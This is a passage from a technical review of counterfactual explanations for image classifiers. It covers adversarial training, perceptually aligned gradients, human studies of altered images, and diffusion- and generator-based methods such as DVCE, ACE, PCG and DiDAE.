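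Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect at this length. With a network adversarially trained on changes of length 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a specific different animal, people named it about 60% of the time. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the change limited to the same length, did not work. The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

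This is much stronger evidence than a slight preference between two options, because people could have chosen the original animal and didn't. But the successful pictures are no longer adversarial examples, because they changed the person's answer as well as the network's. They are closer to what a counterfactual explanation should be.

Gaziv and colleagues found no effect from the ordinary network, while Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias with changes a tenth as large. The tasks explain much of the difference. Gaziv and colleagues counted a change as effective only if it altered the category people named, whereas comparing paired copies, as Veerabadran and colleagues' participants did, could reveal a weaker influence. Veerabadran and colleagues also attacked six networks together and required their changes to survive rotation, resizing and shifting, which probably removed many quirks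 of any single network.

Whether people name a different object depends more on the network than on the size of the change. For changes of length 30, replacing ordinary training with robust training raised the share of people's answers that named a different object from almost nothing to 90%. The network trained on changes of length 3 had more effect on people than those trained on length 1 or length 10, so more robust training did not always increase the effect.

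Changes to an image can also push people towards the correct answer. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that a robust network's score for the true class strongly predicts how often people misidentify a picture, and that altering the picture to raise this score makes it easier to recognise. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) finds that models that predict brain activity respond to small changes along brain-like directions if they are built on robust networks, but not if they are built on standard ones. However, it uses recorded brain scans and does not test what people report seeing.

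### Similar directions, different boundaries

A robust network could move a picture towards what people see as a crab and still place the boundary between "dog" and "crab" where people would not. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied what people see in pictures at a network's boundary. They generated handwritten digits for which one classifier gave two labels similar probabilities, or for which two classifiers gave different labels, using a generative model to keep the digits realistic. They asked 246 people which digit from 0 to 9 they saw in each of 19,943 pictures.

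For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers named one or both of the intended digits. This figure includes pictures that nearly everyone read as the same digit, so it does not show that people were unsure about the same pictures as the network. The correlation between the uncertainty of one network, VGG, and the spread of people's answers is a more direct comparison. It was only 0.08 at first, and rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network further on human responses.

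In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the 50% expected by chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

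The near-chance figures are partly a result of the test's design. The two classifiers being compared gave opposite answers on every picture, so whenever one matched a person, the other did not, and their average agreement had to be 50%. The figures do show that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to people than its rivals. A better measure of agreement with people comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher, because the researchers chose pictures that divide robust classifiers. Even so, people gave consistent answers to many pictures that a robust classifier put on the wrong side of its boundary.

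Gaziv and colleagues found that an image typically had to change about twice as much to disrupt people's answers to the same degree as the robust networks' answers. The strongest effects on people came from changes ten times as large as those the network had trained on. A search that stops as soon as a robust network changes its label may therefore stop too early, at a picture that has begun to look like another animal but that most people would still call a dog.

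## Counterfactuals from adversarially trained classifiers

Gaziv and colleagues altered images of animals, and the alterations changed what people reported seeing only when they came from adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, so a search that returns invisible noise on an ordinary classifier can return pointed ears or wheels on a robust one. The search still changes pixels directly, without a generative model to keep its results realistic.

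### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss in a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\bigr).$$

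For a deep network, the usual procedure only approximates the inner maximum:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image's pixels a small step in a direction that raises the loss.
3. If an image has left the ball or the legal pixel range, move it back to the closest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

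Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent. With 40 repetitions, each adjustment of the weights takes about 41 gradient computations instead of one.

### How the faint feature loses its weight

In the two-number example, each real input has a visible feature $x_1$ equal to the label (1 or −1) and a faint feature $x_2$ equal to 0.05 times the label. For a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the ordinary loss depends only on $w_1 + 0.05w_2$. This sum is 2 for both the weights (1, 20) and the weights (2, 0), so their ordinary loss is the same.

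The worst change in an L2 ball points directly against the weights and leaves

$$w_1 + 0.05\,w_2 - \epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is about −8 for (1, 20), so the classifier gets the altered input wrong. For (2, 0) it is 1, so the answer stays correct.

With weights (1, 20), the worst change turns the input (1, 0.05) into about (0.975, −0.449). For a linear score and the label 1, a training step adds a positive multiple of the input to the weights. Training on the original input would therefore raise both weights, but training on the altered input raises the visible feature's weight and lowers the faint feature's weight.

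The worst-case perturbation changes as the weights change. The weights settle in the direction (1, 0.05), which gives the visible feature twenty times the weight of the faint one. From the input (1, 0), the nearest boundary point is now about (0.0025, −0.05), at a distance of almost 1. With the original weights, it was (0.9975, −0.05), at a distance of 0.05. The same search with the same norm now finds a point where nearly all of the visible feature is gone.

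### Class features within a fixed budget

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported that what robust networks learn tends to align better with human perception. Santurkar and colleagues then used a robust classifier to make rudimentary images by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raised one label's score.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, turned this into a method for counterfactuals. For an image $x$, a target label $t$ and a budget $\epsilon$, they look for

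$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z - x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; p_t(z),$$

where $p_t$ is the classifier's confidence in the target and $z$ must have legal pixel values. This is not the nearest boundary point. The search does not stop when the label changes, but uses the rest of the budget to make the classifier as confident as possible.

With an ordinary network, confidence rose at once, but the images gained only high-frequency noise. With networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 using L2 balls of radius 0.25 or 0.5, the changes often added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. Class features appeared by the time the change to the image reached an L2 radius of 1.0, an average of about 4.6 levels per value on the 0-to-255 scale. Larger photographs from a restricted version of ImageNet also gained class features, but misplaced parts often made it clear that the images were synthetic.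 Augustin and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and collected no ratings.

### Concentrating the change on the object

In larger photographs, an L2 budget tends to spread the change over the background. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, use the L1.5 norm instead:

$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} = \Bigl(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.5}\Bigr)^{1/1.5}.$$

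The effect is easiest to see on a linear score. Under a norm with exponent $p$, the change of a given size that moves the score most alters each value in proportion to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, where $g_i$ is its gradient, until the value reaches the end of its allowed range. A value with half the gradient of another gets half as much change under L2 and a quarter as much under L1.5. As $p$ approaches 1, nearly all the change goes to the values with the largest gradients, which explains why L1 counterfactuals often contain isolated pixels in extreme colours.

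Projected gradient descent requires moving an image back into the ball, and there is no efficient way to do this for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues instead compute the best change for the current gradient, move part of the way towards it and repeat. They run 75 steps from each of five random starting points.

Eighteen machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on visual counterfactuals, judged the results for 94 images. They could select any number of the three versions for each property.

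| | L1, radius 400 | L1.5, radius 50 | L2, radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable change | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

People found meaningful features in most of the L1.5 and L2 pictures but called fewer than 40% of them realistic. Because every picture came from the same robust network, the study cannot measure how much adversarial training contributed. The L1.5 norm has a modest advantage over L2. On photographs with the object's outline marked, the overlap between the changed area and the object scored 0.38 for L1.5 and 0.35 for L2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

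The right budget also depends on the pair of labels. The worst-rated attempt was to turn a paddle into a bearskin, which no version managed within its budget.

### Why a robust network's gradients look meaningful

Perceptually aligned gradients are gradients that highlight features people recognise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute them to off-manifold robustness, which means that a classifier's output changes less when an image moves off the data manifold than when it moves along it.

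For a small random change $u$, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient. If $u_{\text{off}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$ are the parts perpendicular to the manifold, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\bigr]} \;\approx\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the classifier's sensitivity to noise that is off the manifold, and the right side is the share of its gradient that is off the manifold. The two are equal in the limit of small noise, so a classifier that is insensitive to off-manifold noise must have gradients along the manifold. In the two-number example, the real inputs lie on a line in the direction (1, 0.05). The ratio is about 0.99 for the weights (1, 20) and zero for the adversarially trained weights.

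Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, whether along the data manifold or off it. But the classifier's output must still vary along the manifold to separate the training images. Variation in other directions increases the worst-case loss without helping to fit the images, so training tends to remove it.

Srinivas and colleagues also divide an image into a signal, the part that carries information about the label, and a distractor, the part that is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each label, contain only signal. If backgrounds are unrelated to whether an image shows a cat or a dog, such a classifier's gradients would highlight the animal and leave out the background. But with many varied classes, the background may predict the label, which makes it part of the signal. The gradients can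 then highlight something that people consider irrelevant, even though they contain only signal.

In their experiments, off-manifold robustness correlated well with perceptual alignment for several kinds of robust training, but they measured alignment by comparing the gradients with those of generative models, not by asking people. They also distinguish weak and excessive robustness from a middle range in which the classifier comes closest to the ideal one. This could explain why the network trained on changes of intermediate length had the strongest effect on people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.

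### The norm and radius used in training

The most robust linear score for the two-number example depends on which norm limits the adversary's changes. Under an L-infinity limit, the adversary can change both features by the full radius, so any weight on the faint feature helps the adversary more than it helps the classifier. Under an L1 limit, the changes to the two features must add up to no more than the radius, and the adversary does the most damage by changing only the feature with the larger weight. The faint feature's weight can therefore rise to match the visible one's without helping the adversary.

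| Norm of the training ball | Most robust score | Nearest L2 boundary point from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $x_1 + x_2$ | (0.5, −0.5) |
| L2 | $x_1 + 0.05x_2$ | (0.0025, −0.05) |
| L-infinity | $x_1$ | (0, 0) |

So two people could both train a robust classifier on the same data, run the same search and get different explanations.

The ranking in this example does not hold for real images. Boreiko and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network in seven ways and found that L1 training gave the best-looking counterfactuals. L2 training with a radius of 0.1 was too weak, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar images, and a radius of 1.0 brought back some artefacts.

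For ImageNet, they compared versions of ResNet50 using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image network's activations to compare a set of pictures with real ones. A lower score is better. FID is not very informative for ordinary test photographs, because a picture that has hardly changed still looks real. They therefore also started from images unlike the training data, which must change substantially to resemble the target class.

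| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 9.4 | 50.3 |
| L-infinity, radius 4/255 | 62.4% | 8.3 | 39.3 |
| L2, radius 3 | 57.9% | 8.4 | 24.3 |
| L2, then L1 and L-infinity | 57.5% | 6.9 | 22.6 |

The FID figures are for L1.5 counterfactuals of radius 50. A few extra rounds of training against other norms improved the images slightly and reduced accuracy only a little further.

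### At the boundary and beyond it

Even on a robust network, the nearest boundary point may not show a meaningful change. The L2-trained ResNet50 in the table classified 57.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 45.7% when an attack could make changes of up to length 2. About a fifth of the photographs it got right therefore have a boundary point within that distance. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 2 alters each color value by about 1.3 levels on a 0–255 scale, which most people would probably miss. The L2 counterfactuals in the user study were allowed changes six times as large.

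Senthilkumar's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, compared stopping near the boundary with continuing further. One search stopped when the target label's probability passed 0.5. The other continued until the gradient nearly vanished or it had taken 1,000 steps. Both favoured inputs that were typical of the target class according to the network, so the first did not return exactly the nearest boundary point. Senthilkumar measured how far each result was from its 100 nearest neighbours among real examples of the target class.

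| Data and training | Accuracy | Distance, near the boundary | Distance, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Handwritten digits, strongest adversarial | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| California house prices, ordinary | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| California house prices, strongest adversarial | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, adversarial training reduced the distance by 6% near the boundary and by 43% after the longer search, so most of the improvement came after the label had changed. On the housing data, by contrast, it made the results more plausible near the boundary and less plausible beyond it. The networks were very small, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to photographs.

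### Recent robust networks

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, keep the change in compact regions by penalising the number of small windows it touches. For each window, the penalty is

$$1 - \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\sum_i \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr),$$

where the sum covers all the values in the window. An untouched window adds nothing. As the search lowers $\sigma$, even a slightly changed window comes to add almost 1, so it becomes cheaper to make a large change in a few windows than a small one in many. The windows overlap, which favours changes that are next to one another.

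One paper applies an adversarial attack to two robust ImageNet networks, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, and interprets the visible changes as counterfactual explanations. For one photograph, the attack changed the label to "snail" on both networks, but it altered the image differently for each. The evidence is thin because the paper shows only two photographs and reports no human ratings.

Both networks rank highly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Heshmati and colleagues report accuracies of 58.22% and 59.56% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. So even these networks misclassify about two in five photographs, either unaltered or after a change within the benchmark's limit.

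### Robust accuracy without visible features

A classifier can resist adversarial attacks without producing useful counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with random noise instead of adversarial examples. It classified 71.4% of pictures correctly under L2 attacks of length 0.5, but its L2 counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. Another network, adversarially trained with a perceptual distance, reached 62.4% under the same attacks, and its counterfactuals had strong artefacts.

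A classifier can also produce recognisable changes without being very robust. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. They reported high robustness without adversarial training, and attacks on the network produced changes that people could interpret. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr later found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid useful gradients from standard attacks. Attacks adapted to the defence removed most of its reported robustness. So even when a counterfactual has recognisable features, the search may have missed a much smaller, invisible change.

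### The cost in accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Augustin and colleagues trained networks with the same settings except for the size of the L2 ball:

| Images | Ordinary training | Smaller ball | Larger ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (radius 0.25 or 0.5) | 96.2% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.25 or 0.5) | 81.5% | 75.8% | 70.6% |
| House numbers (0.25 or 0.5) | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
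| Restricted ImageNet (1.75 or 3.5) | 96.6% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting. Suppose one strong feature equals the label (1 or −1) 90% of the time, and 100 faint features each average 0.3 times the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. (The numbers are illustrative.) A classifier that predicts the sign of the faint features' average is correct 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift each faint feature's average to −0.3 times the label, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

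*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this proof are not proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature already points to the wrong label and the adversary reverses the faint ones too, the input is more typical of the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes in the benchmark datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On this view, current training methods cause the losses in the table.

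Augustin and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures by also training on unrelated pictures, for which the network had to give every label equal confidence throughout a ball around each one. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 93.5% of unaltered pictures and 70.5% under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 90.8% and 70.4% for ordinary adversarial training with the larger ball. The extra training also made the network less likely to be highly confident about an unrelated picture before any class features had appeared in it.

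### Explaining a different classifier

A bank or hospital that uses an ordinary classifier cannot explain it with counterfactuals from a separately trained robust one, because the two have different weights and sometimes give different answers. In the two-number example, the robust counterfactual removes the visible feature but does not show that the ordinary score has a weight of 20 on the faint one. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary classifiers rely on non-robust features, adversarial training removes part of what an explanation of the ordinary classifier should report.

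Researchers can still use counterfactuals from a robust network to decide what to test in an ordinary one. When Boreiko and colleagues changed pictures to make a robust network label them "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, text-like marks kept appearing. They inspected the 1,300 training photographs for that label and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the same stock-photo company. When they added that company's watermark to test photographs, precision (the share of "Granny Smith" answers that were correct) fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust network and from 90.3% to 53.2% for an ordinary ResNet50.

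These percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith photographs. If that is the number, the ordinary network's false "Granny Smith" answers rose from 3 to 22. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels also had 30 photographs, that is 22 out of about 30,000, so the watermark alone rarely produces this answer. Boreiko and colleagues found a similar problem with "white shark", for which the robust network produced grid-like structures. Many of the training photographs for that label show parts of the cage that protects the diver.

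Both discoveries depended on a person recognising what had appeared in the picture. The watermark was also easy to add to other photographs, so researchers could check directly how the ordinary network responded to it. A search on the robust network could not have led them to test a faint pattern that adversarial training had made that network insensitive to.

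## Searching among realistic images and named attributes

An organisation that has to explain its own classifier can restrict the images that the search may return and leave the weights unchanged, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Most recent methods do this with a generative model, and the search can reach the boundary only through images that the model can generate.

### Searching over codes instead of pixels

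A generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image $g(z)$. The code has far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so the possible outputs form a thin region of pixel space. If training went well, that region approximates the data manifold.

REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019 for tables of data, applies the search of Wachter and colleagues to codes. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give its objective as

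$$\min_z \; d(x, g(z)) + \lambda\, \ell\bigl(f(g(z)),\, y'\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ for the target label $y'$. The procedure is:

1. Encode the original image $x$ as a code $z$.
2. Generate $g(z)$ and compute its distance from $x$ and the classifier's loss.
3. Compute how the weighted sum would change with each number in the code, and adjust the code to reduce it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier gives the target label.

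In the two-number example, where the faint feature is always 0.05 times the visible one, a generator could be $g(z) = (z,\ 0.05z)$. With the ordinary score $x_1 + 20x_2$, the nearest boundary point to (1, 0.05) is about (0.995, −0.05), only 0.1 away. On the generator's line the score is $2z$, so the search has to go to $z = 0$, the point (0, 0), which is about 1 away. The classifier is the same, but reaching its boundary now means removing the visible feature entirely.

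But a classifier with the score $20x_2$, which ignores the visible feature, also reaches its boundary at $z = 0$ and would get the same counterfactual. The generator always changes the two features together, so the search cannot change the faint one alone. A person who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded to the visible feature. Restricting the search to realistic images can therefore make a counterfactual more plausible without making it more faithful.

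### Realistic images that still fool the classifier

Suppose a generator can vary how a lab coat's collar folds, and a classifier labels coats with one particular fold "bathrobe". A search over the generator's codes may soon find that fold. The resulting image could pass for a real photograph, but people would still call the garment a lab coat. A realistic image that the classifier gets wrong in this way is an on-manifold adversarial example.

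Such examples count against Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work that made them with generative models, including *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* and the natural adversarial example method that Pawelczyk and colleagues studied. A more capable generator can make the problem worse, because only a generator that draws fine detail can produce the troublesome fold.

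Distances between codes cause a separate problem, because a generator stretches some parts of the code space and compresses others. A small step may barely alter the image in one place and transform it in another. It may also lead to a code unlike any from training, for which the output is not realistic. One remedy is to measure each step by its effect on the image. Let $J$ record how fast each pixel value changes as each number in the code changes. A small step $u$ then has the length

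$$\sqrt{u^\top J^\top J\,u},$$

which is the L2 length of the resulting change in pixels. This corrects for the stretching but still measures pixels, with all the mismatches between pixel distance and perception.

Zaher and colleagues compared searches with and without this correction on photographs of animals, faces and leaves. Searches without it produced an unnaturally long face and a leaf with a spike. With it, many of the results looked realistic but had not visibly changed into the target class. They judged these pictures by eye while comparing rival methods with their own.

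### DVCE: a diffusion model guided by two classifiers

Diffusion models have become the usual generators for counterfactual images. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

and adjusts a network to predict the noise. As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the noise takes over. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit a photograph, one adds only some of the noise, so that much of the layout survives, and steers the denoising.

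In 2022, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used this to explain classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Their method, DVCE, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original up to step 100 of 200.
2. Estimate the clean image from the noisy one, and give the estimate to the classifier.
3. Compute the direction $g$ that raises the target label's score fastest and the direction $q$ that increases the L1 distance from the original fastest.
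4. Scale both to length 1 and combine them as $0.1\,g - 0.15\,q$.
5. Take one denoising step, shifted in the combined direction, and repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

Scaling the two directions to the same length lets one pair of weights, 0.1 and 0.15, work for different images and classifiers.

With an ordinary classifier, this procedure still hardly changed the picture. For example, when guided by a Swin transformer, it raised the confidence for "weevil" to 99% on a photograph of a ladybird without giving the insect a weevil's features. A diffusion model allows such small changes because an almost unaltered photograph is still realistic.

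Augustin and colleagues therefore bring in a second, adversarially trained classifier. Let $v$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient for the target label and $r$ the robust one's. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, the method follows $r$. Otherwise it follows

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|},$$

where $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ at right angles to $v$. They call this cone projection, because the directions within 30 degrees of $v$ form a cone. A small step along $u$ still raises the ordinary classifier's score, at 87% of the fastest possible rate. In the two-number example, with ordinary weights (1, 20) and robust weights (1, 0.05), the visible feature's share of a step of length 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.54.

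Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the robust classifier may obscure the ordinary one's contribution, and that when the two classifiers' gradients differ greatly, the result depends mainly on the robust one. The formula does not fully support this second claim, because the ordinary gradient has a weight of 0.87 and the robust part only 0.5. But the ordinary gradient often looks like noise, and if the diffusion model removes much of it, most of what a person sees could still come from the robust classifier.

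Some evidence suggests that the ordinary classifier affects the counterfactuals. Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for three ordinary networks with the same diffusion model and the same robust classifier. When they turned a mosque into a stupa or a church, the roofs and towers differed between the networks. The diffusion model was also trained without class labels, so it could not produce a church just because the target was "church".

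In a user study, 20 people found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's images and 48.4% of the L1.5 counterfactuals of Boreiko and colleagues. They rated 34.7% of DVCE's images and 24.6% of the L1.5 counterfactuals as realistic. DVCE also made larger changes, with an average L2 length of 48, compared with 26 for the L1.5 counterfactuals. The study covered only explanations of a robust classifier, for which DVCE does not need the cone projection. It did not test whether people find DVCE's explanations of ordinary classifiers meaningful.

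### ACE: an attack through a denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoid the second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a diffusion model between the altered image and the classifier. Let $F_\tau(x')$ be the result of adding noise to $x'$ up to level $\tau$ and removing it again. ACE minimises

$$L\bigl(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x),$$

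where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target label. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pass the current image through $F_\tau$ and then through the classifier.
2. Trace the gradient back through both networks, adjust the pixels by projected gradient descent, and repeat 50 times.
3. Compare the result with the original, widen the areas that differ most and turn them into a mask $m$.
4. Add noise to the result and denoise it again. At each step, keep the result's pixels inside the mask and replace those outside it with equally noisy pixels from the original.

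If the denoiser removes a faint pattern, the pattern cannot affect the loss, so the attack gains nothing by adding it. In effect, ACE attacks a more robust classifier made of the denoiser and the original network, without changing the network's weights. For small face images, ACE uses only 5 of 50 noise levels, because more noise would also alter the person. The second stage removes unrealistic artefacts that survive the first and restores details the classifier did not need, such as a hairstyle that had changed along with a smile.

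Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on face photographs, with the labels "smile" and "age", and on street scenes, with the labels "forward" and "slow down" for a car. They report a success rate of at least 95%. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists lower rates of 84% for smiles and 78% for age for the version with an L2 penalty on the smaller face images. ImageNet was harder for ACE, which, with an L1 penalty, changed the label for 47% of photographs when swapping zebras and sorrel horses and 85% when swapping two breeds of cat. Jeanneret and colleagues note that the classifier also uses the background, so some target labels make little sense for a given photograph.

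They also tested what they had learned from the edited faces on real ones. Many counterfactuals for "old" contained a frown, so they photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same setting, and the classifier's label changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks as evidence of a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

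These tests involved very few people, but they used photographs that no generator had altered, so the changed answer could not be due to an artefact, as it could with edited pictures. Frowning does not change someone's age, and a person would give both photographs the same label. The second photograph therefore resembles an on-manifold adversarial example, but it still gives the user true and checkable information about the classifier. Whether such an image is a failed explanation depends on whether the user wants to see a member of the target class or to find out what changes the classifier's answer.

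### Starting from a real member of the other class

Most searches start at the original image and stop soon after they cross the decision boundary, so they can get stuck in an adversarial region close to the original. Zaher and colleagues' method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), starts on the other side of the boundary. A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface. Given an image of a cat, for example, PCG takes an arbitrary photograph of a real dog, builds a path of generated images between the two, and then pulls the dog's end of the path towards the cat.

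The path consists of codes $z_0, \ldots, z_T$. PCG measures its length using the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If $h_k(x)$ contains the $N_k$ activations of layer $k$ for image $x$, the quantity to minimise, called the energy, is

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|_2^2.$$

Squaring the steps favours paths that are both short and even. Two steps of 5 give a sum of squares of 50, while steps of 9 and 1 cover the same distance but give 82. The procedure is:

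1. Encode the original and the target-class photograph, and place codes at equal intervals on the straight line between them.
2. Hold both ends fixed and move the other codes to reduce $E$.
3. Release the target end, and minimise $E$ plus $\lambda$ times the classifier's loss on the final image, raising $\lambda$ over time.
4. At intervals, find the images on the path that already have the target label, make the one nearest the original the new end, and insert midpoints to restore the number of codes.

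Zaher and colleagues tested PCG with ordinary VGG-19 classifiers and StyleGAN generators. On animal photographs, REVISE's results were closer to the originals in pixels, with an L2 distance of 0.73 against 1.14 for PCG. But PCG's results were much closer in the features of a second robust network, at 0.31 against 2.70 for REVISE.

The PCG paper describes the robust metric as one that penalises brittle directions, but the formula has nearly the opposite effect on invisible changes. A robust network hardly responds to a faint pattern, so adding one hardly lengthens the path. Suppose $x_1$ is a visible feature and $x_2$ a faint one. The robust feature is $x_1 + 0.05x_2$, the ordinary classifier's score is $x_1 + 20x_2$ with its boundary at 0, and the input is (1, 0). Lowering $x_2$ by 0.05 reaches the boundary and moves the robust feature by only 0.0025, while removing $x_1$ reaches the boundary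 but moves the robust feature by 1. The metric alone would therefore favour the faint change. If PCG avoids such changes, it is probably because the generator cannot draw every faint pattern and the search starts from a real dog image.

For the same reason, a short distance in robust features does not show that a cat has visibly become a dog. As separate evidence of such a visible change, Zaher and colleagues report that, in robust features, PCG's results lay among real images of the target class more often than other methods' results did. The fourth step can still end the path early. If the classifier labels an animal halfway between a cat and a dog as a dog, the path may stop there, and the result would be faithful to the classifier but unconvincing as a picture of a dog.

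### DiDAE: editing one direction at a time

The searches described so far don't specify in advance which parts of an image to change, and may alter hair colour, make-up and apparent sex together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiDAE, a method that restricts each edit to one entry in a dictionary prepared in advance. The entries are directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in the space of representations $z = \Phi(x)$, which a vision foundation model computes from an image $x$. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one attribute, and a coefficient $c_k$ measures how strongly attribute $k$ is present.

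An edit replaces one coefficient with a new value $c_k'$:

$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k.$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image. It reuses noise recovered from the original photograph, which helps preserve the pose, layout and texture.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear copy of it, $P(z) = w \cdot z + b$. Moving along direction $k$ reaches the copy's boundary after a step of

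$$\delta_k^* = -\frac{P(z)}{w \cdot v_k}.$$

If the directions were the two pixels of the earlier example, with weights 3 and 4 and a score of 140, the steps would be −46.7 and −35, and the shorter step would lead to the nearest boundary point under L1. But DiDAE uses $\delta_k^*$ only to check whether an edit would cross the boundary, and moves the coefficient all the way to the largest or smallest value found among a set of real images. The result is usually some way past the boundary, where the change should be easier to see.

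If people have labelled attributes such as blond hair, a formula can produce a dictionary of perpendicular directions whose coefficients follow the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, the dictionary can consist of the directions along which the representations vary most, or it can come from a sparse autoencoder, which allows more directions than the representation has dimensions. DiDAE needs no gradients or repeated optimisation for each image, so it made about 14 edited faces per second on one graphics processor.

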